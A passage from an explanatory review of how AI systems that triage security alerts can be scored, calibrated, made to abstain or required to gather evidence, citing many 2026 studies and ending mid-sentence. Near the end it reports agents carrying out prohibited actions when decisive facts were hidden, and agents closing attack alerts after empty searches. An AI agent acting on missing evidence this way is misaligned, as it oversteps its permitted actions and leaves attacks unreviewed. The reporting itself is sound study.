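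Xiao and colleagues withheld parts of the input and found three sources of this skill. The judge can tell from the question alone whether a case is of a kind that models often get wrong. It can compare the answer with its own knowledge, and it can use cues in the response's wording, such as hedges. All three sources could exist in triage, where some types of alert are harder than others and a strained explanation may be a warning sign.

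The judge handled new models better than new subject matter. When it was trained on exam questions and tested on trivia, it ranked answers as well as a judge trained on trivia, but its ECE rose to 0.105. A correction fitted on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 labelled answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. A trained judge therefore still needs correction on local data, as a model's own score does.

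### CrowdStrike's classifier and judge

Khanna and colleagues tested the idea on real security alerts from Windows computers, which analysts had labelled as malicious or benign. They used 388,336 alerts from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for validation (choosing settings), and 42,686 from the following week for the final test.

The classifier is Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model from Nvidia with 30 billion parameters. The team first ran an automatic search for a better prompt. An unrestricted search reached 87.5% accuracy in validation but filled the prompt with rigid numerical rules. The team instead chose a prompt with 72.0% accuracy that tells the model to weigh all the evidence. Next, the team trained the model on samples of its own reasoning that had led to the right label. For cases it got wrong, the untrained model was given the right label and wrote an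 analysis to support it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the classifier for each correct label. Its accuracy reached 87.7% in validation and 82.6% in the test.

The judge is another copy of the same 30B model. To train it, the team ran the classifier four times on every training detection and marked each verdict as right or wrong. The judge reads the detection, the classifier's reasoning and the label, then produces a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". Its score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of both words. The judge writes no reasoning first, so it doesn't commit to an answer before giving that probability.

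On the validation data, the team looked for the thresholds that would meet the analysts' precision targets, 98% for closing and 99% for prioritising, with the highest recall. It then applied them unchanged to the test week. For comparison, the team trained a third copy of the model to return a label without reasoning and used the label's token probability as the score:

| Action and system | Precision in validation | Precision in test | Recall in test |
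|---|---|---|---|
| Close as benign, direct label | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Close as benign, reasoning and judge | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Prioritise as malicious, direct label | 99.0% | 98.3% | 34.7% |
| Prioritise as malicious, reasoning and judge | 99.0% | 98.9% | 53.0% |

The judge clearly did better than the direct-label model on malicious alerts. It moved 53.0% of them to the front of the queue, and its precision barely changed from validation to test. Even with a looser threshold, the direct-label model could reach only 45.7%, at 98.1% precision.

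In the test week, 9.2% of the alerts the system would have closed as benign were malicious, more than four times the 2% that the analysts had accepted. Judging by its precision and recall figures, a sample of 1,000 test detections was about 39% benign. If the whole week had the same mix, the system would have closed about 1,100 malicious detections, compared with about 60 for the direct-label model.

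The recall figures of 64.8% and 21.8% therefore compare two systems with very different error rates. With its threshold chosen for 95% precision in validation, the direct-label model had 89.2% precision and 75.6% recall in the test. Its precision was nearly as high as that of the judge's closing tier, and its recall was much higher. At the same 95% target, the judge was worse on both measures, with 87.2% precision and 74.0% recall. So the study doesn't show that the judge closes more benign alerts at equal precision.

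The direct-label model also became less precise at its looser threshold, where it closed more alerts. Its precision fell from 95.7% in validation to 89.2% in the test, and stayed high only for the alerts with the very highest scores. Khanna and colleagues attribute the judge's drop to the classifier, which was 4.4 points less accurate in the test week than in validation. They recommend monitoring and periodic recalibration. The validation figures were probably also too favourable, because the team used the same two weeks to choose the version of the judge and to set its thresholds.

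Reasoning may not have made the verdicts more accurate. Khanna and colleagues give no overall accuracy for the direct-label model, but at its loosest thresholds it correctly labelled 75.6% of the benign detections and 88.6% of the malicious ones. Since 39% of detections were benign, it labelled at least 83% of all detections correctly, compared with 82.6% for the classifier that reasons. Reasoning may still be worth having because it gives the analyst an explanation.

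Training the judge was essential. An untrained copy of the same model gave nearly every verdict a score close to 0.73, so no useful threshold met the 98% target and recall was zero. With a trained judge, even the untrained classifier reached 39.2% benign recall, though its precision in the test was 88.7%. Khanna and colleagues do not report the judge's calibration error, so its scores may rank verdicts well without being accurate probabilities.

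General-purpose models did much worse than the trained classifier. On the sample of 1,000 detections, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 54.8%. Calling every detection malicious would have scored about 61%. All three models tended to answer "benign". Opus gave that verdict to 97% of the benign detections but also to more than half of the malicious ones, so only 54% of its "benign" verdicts were right. Its "malicious" verdicts were right 96% of the time. These models are no longer Anthropic's newest. They also had no training on how this company's analysts label alerts, so the gap may reflect that missing training more than general ability.

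The authors all work for CrowdStrike, and the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The input could also include notes from the company's own human threat hunters, described as "highly valuable" in the team's original prompt. Some of the system's accuracy may therefore come from people who had already looked at the case.

### Replacing labels with agreement

Few organisations have 388,336 labelled detections. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes a method that needs no labels. The model answers each of several hundred questions twice, and software records whether the two answers agree. A single comparison is not very informative, so the method pools comparisons over questions with similar scores. If the model gave 100 answers a token probability of about 0.9, and the second answer matched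 the first for 70 of them, the corrected confidence is 0.70. Isotonic regression fits this relation over the whole range of scores. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

A more elaborate version first trains a small predictor of agreement on the model's internal state, which can change the ranking of answers as well as the numbers. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions with nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. These are averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

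| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Predictor trained on agreement (five answers per question) | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Predictor trained on correct answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Agreement gave most of the improvement in calibration that labels did. Stated confidence did poorly, even though Zollo and colleagues picked the best of ten prompts for it. The base-model scores that worked for Tan and colleagues also failed on reasoning models. When the base version of a Qwen3 model scored the full response, its AUROC was below 0.5 for all five sizes tested, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The agreement method did worse on unfamiliar data. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the predictor on one set of general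 questions and used it on another, the ECE averaged 0.157.

The method is mathematically guaranteed only to make confidence match the rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. The error in predicting correctness can be as large as the error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. That gap is large when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a classifier always calls one kind of attack benign, and these attacks make up 10% of the queue. If it is right about everything else, its verdicts agree 100% of the time, so the method would give them all a confidence of 100%, although only 90% are right.

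When a model reasons, the errors that remain are more likely to be repeated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On a ten-option exam, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same question matched 60% of the time without reasoning and 75% with it. The rate rose in all ten model-dataset comparisons. Larger models also repeat their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Bahuguna, put financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several wordings. The models got about nine in ten right, but nearly half of their errors were identical in every wording.

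Agreement between answers is harder to rely on in triage because there are so few possible verdicts. If the only choices are "malicious" and "benign", any two wrong answers about the same case must match, while wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ. Zollo and colleagues did not test their method on triage.

### Blind spots that two models share

A judge can also repeat the classifier's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

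shared errors = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a classifier and a judge reading the same alerts each call 10% of attacks benign. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss 3.7%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 2.8%, while keeping it at 0.3 and halving the judge's error rate reduces it to about 2.5%.

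Teams often choose a judge from a different developer, hoping that its errors will be independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, reading each model's view of a claim from its internal state. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method of reading the internal states, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge is therefore a better choice than a merely different one. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

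Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had similar difficulty telling whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

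Judges also tend to err by approving wrong answers, and in a closing tier each such error leaves an attack unreviewed. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges it tested were wrong answers accepted as correct. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family.

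CrowdStrike's judge and classifier start from the same base model, so without training they would probably share many blind spots. Training the judge on analysts' labels can help it avoid some of these. If the classifier keeps dismissing a remote-access tool that attackers favour, and analysts catch those mistakes, the judge can learn to give such verdicts a low score. It can't learn this about attack techniques that are missing from the training data or that analysts mislabelled. The judge also reads the same detection as the classifier, so if the verdict depends on a fact missing from the record, such as whether an administrator was really working that night, the judge can't supply it.

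Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the number of pairs that both models accept in full is a minimum count of their shared errors. But the check finds almost nothing when models have been trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples of shared errors. It too was much less reliable on unfamiliar cases, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds of claim, compared with 0.82 on the kinds it had trained on.

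## The case for abstaining under a guaranteed error limit

A triage team may not need a reliable probability for every case, which is what correcting a score and training a judge both aim to provide. If the team lets a system close alerts, it mainly cares how many of the closed alerts are attacks. It can estimate that by checking a sample, even if the scores aren't reliable probabilities. The system then needs a rule that chooses which cases to decide and limits the errors among them. It abstains on the rest, meaning it passes them to a person or another model.

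### Trading coverage for accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. On the bank messages, Qwen's risk is 23% when it decides every message and 5.5% when it decides only the half with the highest scores. These results are two points on a risk–coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a badly calibrated model can still have a good curve.

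*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A team can set the risk and maximize coverage, as the CrowdStrike analysts did when they asked for 98% precision. Or it can set the coverage and minimize risk, which suits a team that knows how many alerts its staff can review.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in papers of 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, the system decides a case only if its most likely label has a probability above some threshold. The costs of errors and reviews set the threshold, as they do for closing alerts, but the rule works only if the probabilities are right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, removed that condition by choosing the threshold from labelled examples. On a standard photo-recognition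 test, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with a probability of 99.9%, while the system still decided almost 60% of the photos. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.)

### Conformal prediction for two verdicts

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for any model by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. With two possible verdicts, the set can contain "benign", "malicious", both or neither. If it contains exactly one label, the system decides the case. Otherwise a person reviews it.

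The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the developers did not use to train the model. For an error level of 10%, it works like this:

1. Give each of these cases a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A benign alert to which the model gave 0.85 for "benign" gets 0.15, and one with only 0.20 for "benign" gets 0.80.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With n cases, take the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 cases, this is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
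3. For a new alert, calculate the same score for each possible label and keep the labels that score 0.70 or less. These are the labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If a new alert has a probability of 0.85 for "benign" and 0.15 for "malicious", only "benign" stays in the set, so the system closes the alert. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, both labels stay and the alert goes to an analyst. With a more accurate model, the 900th score might be only 0.20. A label would then need a probability of at least 0.80, so the second alert would get an empty set and still go to an analyst.

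The method assumes that the new alert and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new alert's score for its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the threshold is then higher and more alerts get both labels.

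The guarantee is that, on average over all cases, at least 90% of the sets contain the true label. Papers also call this share "coverage", but it differs from the share of cases the system decides, so it will be called conformal coverage here. It is easy to mistake for 90% accuracy on the decided cases. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so these sets add to conformal coverage without settling anything, and the errors are concentrated in the remaining cases. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the error rate for sets with a single label:

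error rate among decided cases = (error level − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

The error rate among decided cases can be much higher than the overall error rate. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used the electrical activity of the uterus to predict which pregnancies would end early. Conformal coverage was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both outcomes. Those sets could not be wrong, so all the errors, about 10% of cases, were in the other 27.3%. The error rate among decided cases was therefore about 37%.

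High overall conformal coverage can also hide errors on a rare class. For example, a system that calls every alert benign has a conformal coverage of 98% if 2% of alerts are attacks. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) reports a less extreme case in software that checks passport photos against 14 requirements. Overall conformal coverage was about 90%, as intended, but for one requirement, the sets contained the right answer for only 37% of the photos that broke it.

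The class-conditional version, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each label, using only past cases with that label. At an error level of 10%, an attack has at most a 10% chance of getting a prediction set without "malicious", so on average the system closes at most 10% of attacks. In the passport study, this method brought average conformal coverage for rule-breaking photos to between 89% and 92% on all 14 requirements.

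But the guarantee made the system no better at telling good photos from bad. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tuned ordinary confidence thresholds to produce about as many retakes, they wrongly rejected fewer acceptable photos. Guaranteeing all 14 answers at once meant retaking nearly every photo, and triage systems that ask several questions about each alert could have the same problem.

A strict limit also requires enough past attacks in the labelled sample. To let through at most 2% of attacks, the method needs at least 49. With fewer, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the method keeps "malicious" in every set and the system closes nothing.

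Even the class-conditional version doesn't limit the share of attacks among closed alerts. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 alerts in a queue are attacks, and the system closes 5,000 alerts. At an error level of 10%, up to 20 attacks will be closed on average, which is 0.4% of the closed alerts. If 4,000 of the alerts were attacks and the system still closed 5,000, the closed attacks could average as many as 400, or 8%.

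### Certifying a threshold with Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test, a method from *Learn then Test* (2021), can limit the share of attacks among closed alerts directly. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, applied it to yes/no decisions such as whether to let a message through. Suppose a security team wants at most 2% of its closed alerts to be attacks and accepts a 5% chance that the method picks a threshold that breaks this limit. The steps are:

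1. List some candidate thresholds, from the one that closes the fewest alerts to the one that closes the most, before looking at the labelled sample.
2. Apply the first threshold to the sample. Count the alerts it would close, N, and the attacks among them, K.
3. Calculate the probability of finding K or fewer attacks among N closed alerts if the true share were exactly 2%. This is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is 5% or less, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold certified.

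With α for the limit, the p-value is

p = sum over k from 0 to K of (N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k)

A test of three thresholds might go like this:

| Threshold | Alerts closed | Attacks among them | Observed share | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.018 | Certified |
| Medium | 400 | 3 | 0.75% | 0.041 | Certified |
| Loose | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.24 | Stop |

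The team uses the medium threshold. The loose one also met the 2% limit in the sample, but a threshold with a true error rate of 2% would do at least that well in about a quarter of samples.

The guarantee works because the method tests the thresholds in order. To certify any threshold that breaks the limit, it must first certify the earliest such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. So even if the scores aren't calibrated, in at least 95% of possible samples the method returns either a threshold that meets the limit or none at all.

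Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn-then-Test with two simpler rules. One treats the scores as true probabilities, so that for a 5% limit it lets through everything with a score below 5%. The other picks the loosest threshold that met the limit in the labelled sample. They tried six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and dataset, and accepted a 10% chance of failure for Learn-then-Test:

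| Rule | Results with a measurable error rate (of 282) | Limit exceeded on test data | Average excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat scores as probabilities | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Meet the limit in the sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn-then-Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

At the 5% limit, Learn-then-Test certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations, though none of the 10 exceeded the limit. It can also loosen a threshold that is too strict. On one content-moderation dataset with a 15% limit, the threshold set by treating Jev's scores as probabilities let through 68.7% of the harmless messages, and Learn-then-Test raised this to 96.8%. The share of harmful messages among those let through rose from 3.3% to 12.8%, still within the limit.

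Guaranteeing an error limit reduces coverage, by an amount that depends on the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested a 99% accuracy guarantee on short user requests in Portuguese, drawing 10,000 samples of 1,000 requests each. With the loosest threshold that met the target in the sample, Jev decided 848 of every 1,000 requests on average, but its true accuracy was below 99% for 39% of the samples. Learn-then-Test reduced that share to 1.4%, but Jev then decided only 338 of every 1,000 requests. For a more accurate model trained on this task, coverage fell much less, from 953 requests to 851.

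A strict limit requires many labelled cases even when the system makes no errors. To certify a 2% limit with a 5% chance of failure, the sample must contain at least 149 closed alerts, none of them an attack. Even that limit may be too loose, because if 2% of all alerts are attacks, a system that closes every alert meets it. A 0.2% limit would be meaningful in such a queue, but it requires at least 1,497 closed alerts without a single attack. The team could also add a class-conditional limit on the share of attacks the system closes.

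Like the analysts' 98% precision, the certified limit applies to closed alerts as a group, so a few of them may be far riskier than the rest. It also covers only the risk that the validation sample was unrepresentative by chance. CrowdStrike's judge had thousands of closed alerts in its validation data, so a certificate would not have prevented its loss of precision when the next week's alerts were harder.

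Learn-then-Test accepts any score that ranks cases, including one from a dialogue between models. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to hard science questions while Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. On 77% of the questions, Sonnet kept its original answer and Haiku accepted it. Of those answers, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than on the remaining questions. On a harder exam with weaker pairs of models, the challenger's acceptance sometimes gave no useful signal, or even favoured wrong answers. A test on labelled cases from the team's own queue would expose such a failure before the system closed any cases.

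### Abstention on human-rights cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system with an abstention layer on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted from the facts whether the Court had found a violation, which it had in 89.8% of the cases. It scored how strongly each paragraph pointed to a violation, then combined the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored a sample of 200 cases, half of which were violations. A simpler program, which uses only word frequencies and was trained on 9,000 other cases, scored all 1,000.

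The more elaborate ways of combining evidence made calibration much worse. When Claude gave a single probability for each case, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.158. Using Bayesian odds and Dempster-Shafer rules to combine its paragraph scores raised the ECE to 0.457, while averaging the scores gave 0.160. For GPT-5.5, the ECE rose from 0.205 to 0.463.

The Bayesian method starts with the general odds of a violation and multiplies them by a factor for each paragraph. Saka set the starting probability at 89.8%, or odds of 8.8 to 1, although only half the sampled cases were violations. Each paragraph's factor was its own odds divided by 8.8. A paragraph with a score of 0.70, or odds of 2.3 to 1, therefore had a factor of 0.27 and counted as evidence against a violation. In one case where the Court did find a violation, Claude gave all nine paragraphs scores above 0.5, but the formula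 returned a probability of 0.12. The effect in this case was a pull away from the majority verdict, although Saka describes it as a pull towards that verdict.

Even with the right starting probability of 50%, the same nine scores give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation, because the formula treats overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence. Dempster-Shafer rules can leave some of each paragraph's weight undecided, but they also become overconfident when there are many paragraphs. With the word-frequency program's scores, they led to a firm verdict in only a few cases, and about three-quarters of those were wrong.

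Saka then dropped the Dempster-Shafer rules, reduced the effect of overlapping paragraphs and recalibrated the scores. The new system had a separate threshold for each verdict, chosen so that an upper bound on the error rate stayed below 5%. Saka compared it with an untuned conformal system on 200 random splits of the 1,000 cases:

| System | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases | Wrong decisions without review, as a share of all cases |
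|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Tuned | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% |

These results must come from the word-frequency program, because the language models scored only 200 cases. The tuned system also left 86% of the cases to people. Its accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because answering "violation" every time would have been right in 89.8% of cases, more often than the untuned system was. Errors on the rare "no violation" class exceeded the 5% limit in 46% of the splits, because each split had too few such cases to set a reliable threshold.

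The results with language models are weaker. Using Claude's single probability and a 90% conformal coverage target, the system decided 50.6% of the 200 sampled cases and got about 14% of those wrong. With the combined paragraph scores (without Dempster-Shafer), it decided only 21.5% and got about 22% wrong. The second system was less accurate on the cases it decided, but Saka presents it as safer because it sent 87% of its potential errors to a person, compared with 69% for the first. It did so by deciding fewer cases. Saka, the study's only author, works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company that may have a commercial interest in selective automation.

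### Whether models abstain sensibly by themselves

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions to test a simpler approach, telling a model the penalty for errors and letting it choose when to abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored zero, so a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ). For a penalty of 100, that is 99%. The models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to base the decision on their confidence.

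Software that applied the formula to the models' stated confidence did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it raised GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was too high for the formula to work well.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success by rewarding abstention. Its prompt asks the model for its confidence, states the points for each outcome and adds principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so the model should answer only when it is at least 70% confident. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini originally answered 97% of the time, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With I-CALM it answered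 56% of the time, and 36% of its answers were wrong.

Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers it would have got right. But I-CALM wasn't always better than a threshold in software. When Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM had, only 32% were wrong. For the small Llama model they tested, I-CALM was better, with 52% wrong compared with 57% for the ranking.

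The model didn't maximize its points. In a separate test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the share to 28.5%. At that reward, the model would have earned the most points by always abstaining, because a right answer earned only 1 point. But it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

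Models adjust when told which kind of mistake is dangerous. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. In some prompts, they warned that one of the two answers was risky. The models mostly became less likely to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task.

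Servajean and Servajean measured this with signal detection theory, which treats a choice as a cutoff on a scale of evidence. GPT-5's cutoff was always more than 0.6 standard deviations from neutral, on the cautious side. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 84% of attacks and 84% of benign alerts. Moving its cutoff 0.6 standard deviations toward caution would reduce missed attacks from 16% to about 5% and raise false alarms from 16% to 34%. But the models had no option to abstain, and the prompts didn't vary the size of the risk. The experiment shows that models can shift in the right direction, but not that they can shift by the right amount, which a team also needs.

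A model's decision to abstain carries some information about whether its answer would be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong, but their confidence scores differed more between answering and abstaining than between right and wrong answers. A team can use abstention as one more signal, but should keep the threshold in its own software, where it can test the result against labelled cases.

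### Learning to defer

Abstention helps only if whoever receives the case does better than the model. Learning to defer takes this into account by training the system to compare its own likely error with that of the person who would review the case. If a mistake costs M and a review costs R, the system should defer when

(model's error rate − person's error rate) × M > R

Suppose avoiding one mistake is worth 50 analyst reviews, and the model has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two alerts. A threshold on the model's confidence would treat the two alerts alike, even if an analyst would be wrong about the first 1% of the time and the second 9% of the time. Deferring the first alert to the analyst takes one review and prevents errors worth an expected 4.5 reviews. Deferring the second also takes one review but prevents errors worth an expected half a review.

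People can do better than the model partly because they can find facts missing from the record, for example by phoning the administrator. Brom and Weigang prove that no threshold can raise accuracy above what the input allows.

Training such a system requires records of people's decisions on similar cases and the correct answers. Some methods train the verdict and the deferral decision together, while others add a deferral rule to a finished model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies the approach to a fixed language model, updating the deferral rule as reviews come in. The system receives outcomes only for the cases it defers, and the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the reviewers are.

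Reviewers also differ from one another. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three security analysts sorted the same queue of alerts. One escalated 62.2% of them, another 24.2% and the third 17.2%. A deferral rule based on their average performance could therefore be wrong for all three.

The guarantees of conformal prediction and Learn-then-Test also do not cover reviewers' mistakes. If a system decides 40% of a queue with a 2% error rate and reviewers decide the rest with a 10% error rate, the error rate for the whole queue is 6.8%.

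## The case for requiring evidence instead of trusting a score

Correction, trained judges and error guarantees all start from a score, and a score can only summarise what the system looked at. Suppose an agent, a language model that can run searches, investigates an employee's login from a new country. It searches one set of logs, finds nothing and returns "benign, 97%". The most important fact is whether the employee was travelling, and if the agent never checked that, the 97% is little evidence about it. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), search tools make agents overconfident. A tool that runs code reports an error when the code fails, but a web search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question, and the agent treats the search itself as "due diligence".

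Some researchers therefore want to specify which facts a system must establish before it may close a case. For the login, these might be a travel booking and a normal pattern of downloads afterwards. Without these facts, the alert stays open regardless of its score.

This approach makes sense if models are better at judging facts than at collecting them, and there is some evidence that they are. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested five models on simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. When Claude Opus 5 only had to decide whether a given action should go ahead, it was right 97.7% of the time. When it had to investigate and then take a single action, it succeeded 60.3% of the time. Nearly all its failures came from acting before it had established the required facts. Once it had them, every action it took was correct.

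### When a search finds nothing

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes giving each required fact a status: resolved, empty match (the search worked but found nothing), lookup error or stale. If any required fact is unresolved, the system may only abstain or escalate, and it must name what is missing. An empty match counts as proof that nothing happened only if the source covers enough of what might have happened. Song does not test this design.

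An empty search result is stronger evidence that an alert is harmless when the search would have found most attacks. Suppose 10% of a certain type of alert are attacks, and a search never returns anything for the harmless ones. If the search would find traces of 95% of attacks, an empty result lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to about 0.6%. If it would find traces of only 40%, the chance is still about 6%. A search that failed outright leaves the chance at 10%, but *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites research showing that tools usually fail silently and that agents treat an empty result as data.

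*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, measured the effect on security triage. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded computer and network logs through a search system like those that SOCs use. The agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then escalates the alert or closes it. The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, of which 225 were attack-related. The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, all with the same model (GPT-4.1) and the same search tools. The counts in this table follow from the reported rates:

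| Method | How it works | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote over three ReAct investigations | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
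| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification missed the most attacks, although it used more than six times as many tokens.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Three of the other methods also closed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing, and Direct-Prompt closed 80%. Searching longer didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% when two did.

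Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closed alerts and 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding nothing had not made an alert any safer to close.

Attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so these figures don't prove that the empty results caused the errors. Experiments that remove evidence come closer to showing cause. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid facts that determined whether an agent was allowed to carry out a request, such as the limit on a payment. GPT-6-Luna carried out a prohibited action on 3% of tasks when it had all the facts, and did so at least once on 21% of tasks when critical facts were hidden. The figure was 3% again when it could query an audit tool for the missing facts. But the tool only helps if the agent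 uses it before acting. Qwen3-14B often didn't, and its figure fell only from 97% to 94%.

Lin and colleagues also withheld one decisive record from three of their models, which still acted in about half of the cases. Adding a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. This is a reason to have ordinary software check that the required facts are present rather than rely on a general instruction to the model.

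### Asking the agent to check itself

In ALERT-BENCH, using self-review to catch premature verdicts introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and broke 79, mostly by turning correct closures into false alarms. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and broke 132, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its verdict, it retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

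Models may also be bad at detecting their own errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models that often failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected identical mistakes when they came from an outside source. This suggests giving the review to a separate agent. But a reviewer primed to find faults can spoil correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites experiments in which agents did this after being told the work was faulty.

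*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction can improve results, particularly on complex tasks, and that the gains were more stable when the model consulted outside sources. A review that brings in new evidence therefore seems more likely to help than one that rereads the same records.

### Stricter proof for closing an alert

The ALERT-BENCH researchers used these findings to design AIDA, which divides an investigation among three agents:

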